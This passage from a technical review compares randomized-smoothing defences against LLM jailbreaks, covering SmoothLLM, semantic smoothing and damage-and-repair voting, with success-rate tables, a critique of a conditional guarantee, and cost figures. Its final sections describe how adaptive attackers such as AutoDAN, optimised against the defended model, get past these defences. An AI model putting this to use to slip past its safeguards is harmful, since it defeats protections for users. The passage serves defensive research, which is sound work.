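|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Average of the other four | 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
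| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

Neither defence lowered the average. Under semantic smoothing, the copies of a prompt tended to be all safe or all harmful, so voting usually changed nothing. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the defences could only have made them worse. The evidence on benefits comes from the other two models.

Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03) could be due to chance, because Pratap and colleagues ran 30 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the rise happened because random characters leave the request intact but disturb the surface features that the model's refusals depend on. This fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that small random changes to embeddings can break refusals. If the explanation is right, such a model's refusals are more fragile than the attack, which is the opposite of SmoothLLM's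 assumption.

### Repairing the copies before the vote

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two text methods. Their defence damages characters or words in each copy, then has a model repair the copy with one of the seven rewrites from semantic smoothing. If the vote favours answering, the user gets a reply to the original prompt. The results for Qwen2.5 7B include AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies:

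| Defence | PAIR | PAIR against the defended model | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 28% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 14% | 16% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Damage and repair, learned choice | 10% | 12% | 38% | 58.0% |

The repair step preserves most of the model's usefulness, and the combination beats both earlier methods. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeds on more than a third of requests, even with prompts written for the undefended model.

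The "guarantee" in the title is conditional. Lin and colleagues prove that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each of the N copies gets a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this is 89%. That is stricter than necessary, since the exact calculation gives about 70%, but either way the copies must already be mostly safe.

To show that more damage achieves this, they assume that refusals rise by at least L for each unit of text changed. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term means a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum. If changing 1% of the text adds ten percentage points of refusals, damaging about 9% of the text is enough with ten copies. If it adds half a point, the formula gives a figure above 170%, which is impossible. For an attack that survives rewording, the rate could be close to zero.

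Other replies concern where to add the noise and how to judge the answers. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) compared noise in the text, the embeddings and the middle layers, and found that noise in the embeddings was the most effective at reactivating a model's own refusals. It also reports that its detector remains effective against attacks adapted to it. Better judges would help the methods that vote on whole answers. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavily damaged prompts often produced replies pointing out "unrelated words and symbols", which several common judges count as successful jailbreaks.

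### Cost and attackers who know the defence

Ten copies take about ten times as much computation as one, plus any rewriting and judging. Lin and colleagues report 0.7 seconds for one run, 1.6 for two copies and 7.7 for ten. RESTA needs less computation because it votes only on the opening. For a 500-token reply, it generates the first 20 tokens ten times and the other 480 once. That makes 680 tokens, 36% more than usual, though it also has to process the prompt in every copy. For images, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 copies on four data-centre chips and 38 seconds for 1,000. The certified radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000.

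Two copies of a prompt are often enough against fragile attacks. With 10% of the characters in each copy swapped, they cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. A tie counts as safe, so an attack has to succeed on both copies, and a 20% success rate per copy becomes 4%. If the system refuses on a tie, the same rule can also block honest questions. When each copy of a borderline but honest question has a 10% chance of being refused, the system refuses the question 19% of the time with two copies, but only about 0.2% of the time with ten.

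Robey and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to disrupt it. That advantage disappears when an attacker copies a readable prompt from a public forum.

In their own test against an attacker who knows about the defence, they optimised suffixes on a simplified, differentiable version of it, and these worked no better than ordinary suffixes. Readable attacks do better. Besides PAIR, Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN, which automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks, directly against the defended Vicuna, and it succeeded 56% of the time against SmoothLLM and 42% against semantic smoothing. Hase and colleagues didn't test RESTA in this way.

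An attacker who knows about the defence needs a prompt that still works in most of its altered copies, and testing candidates on the defended model selects for such prompts. Averaging removes small unsafe regions, so this search leads towards broad ones, where averaging offers no protection.
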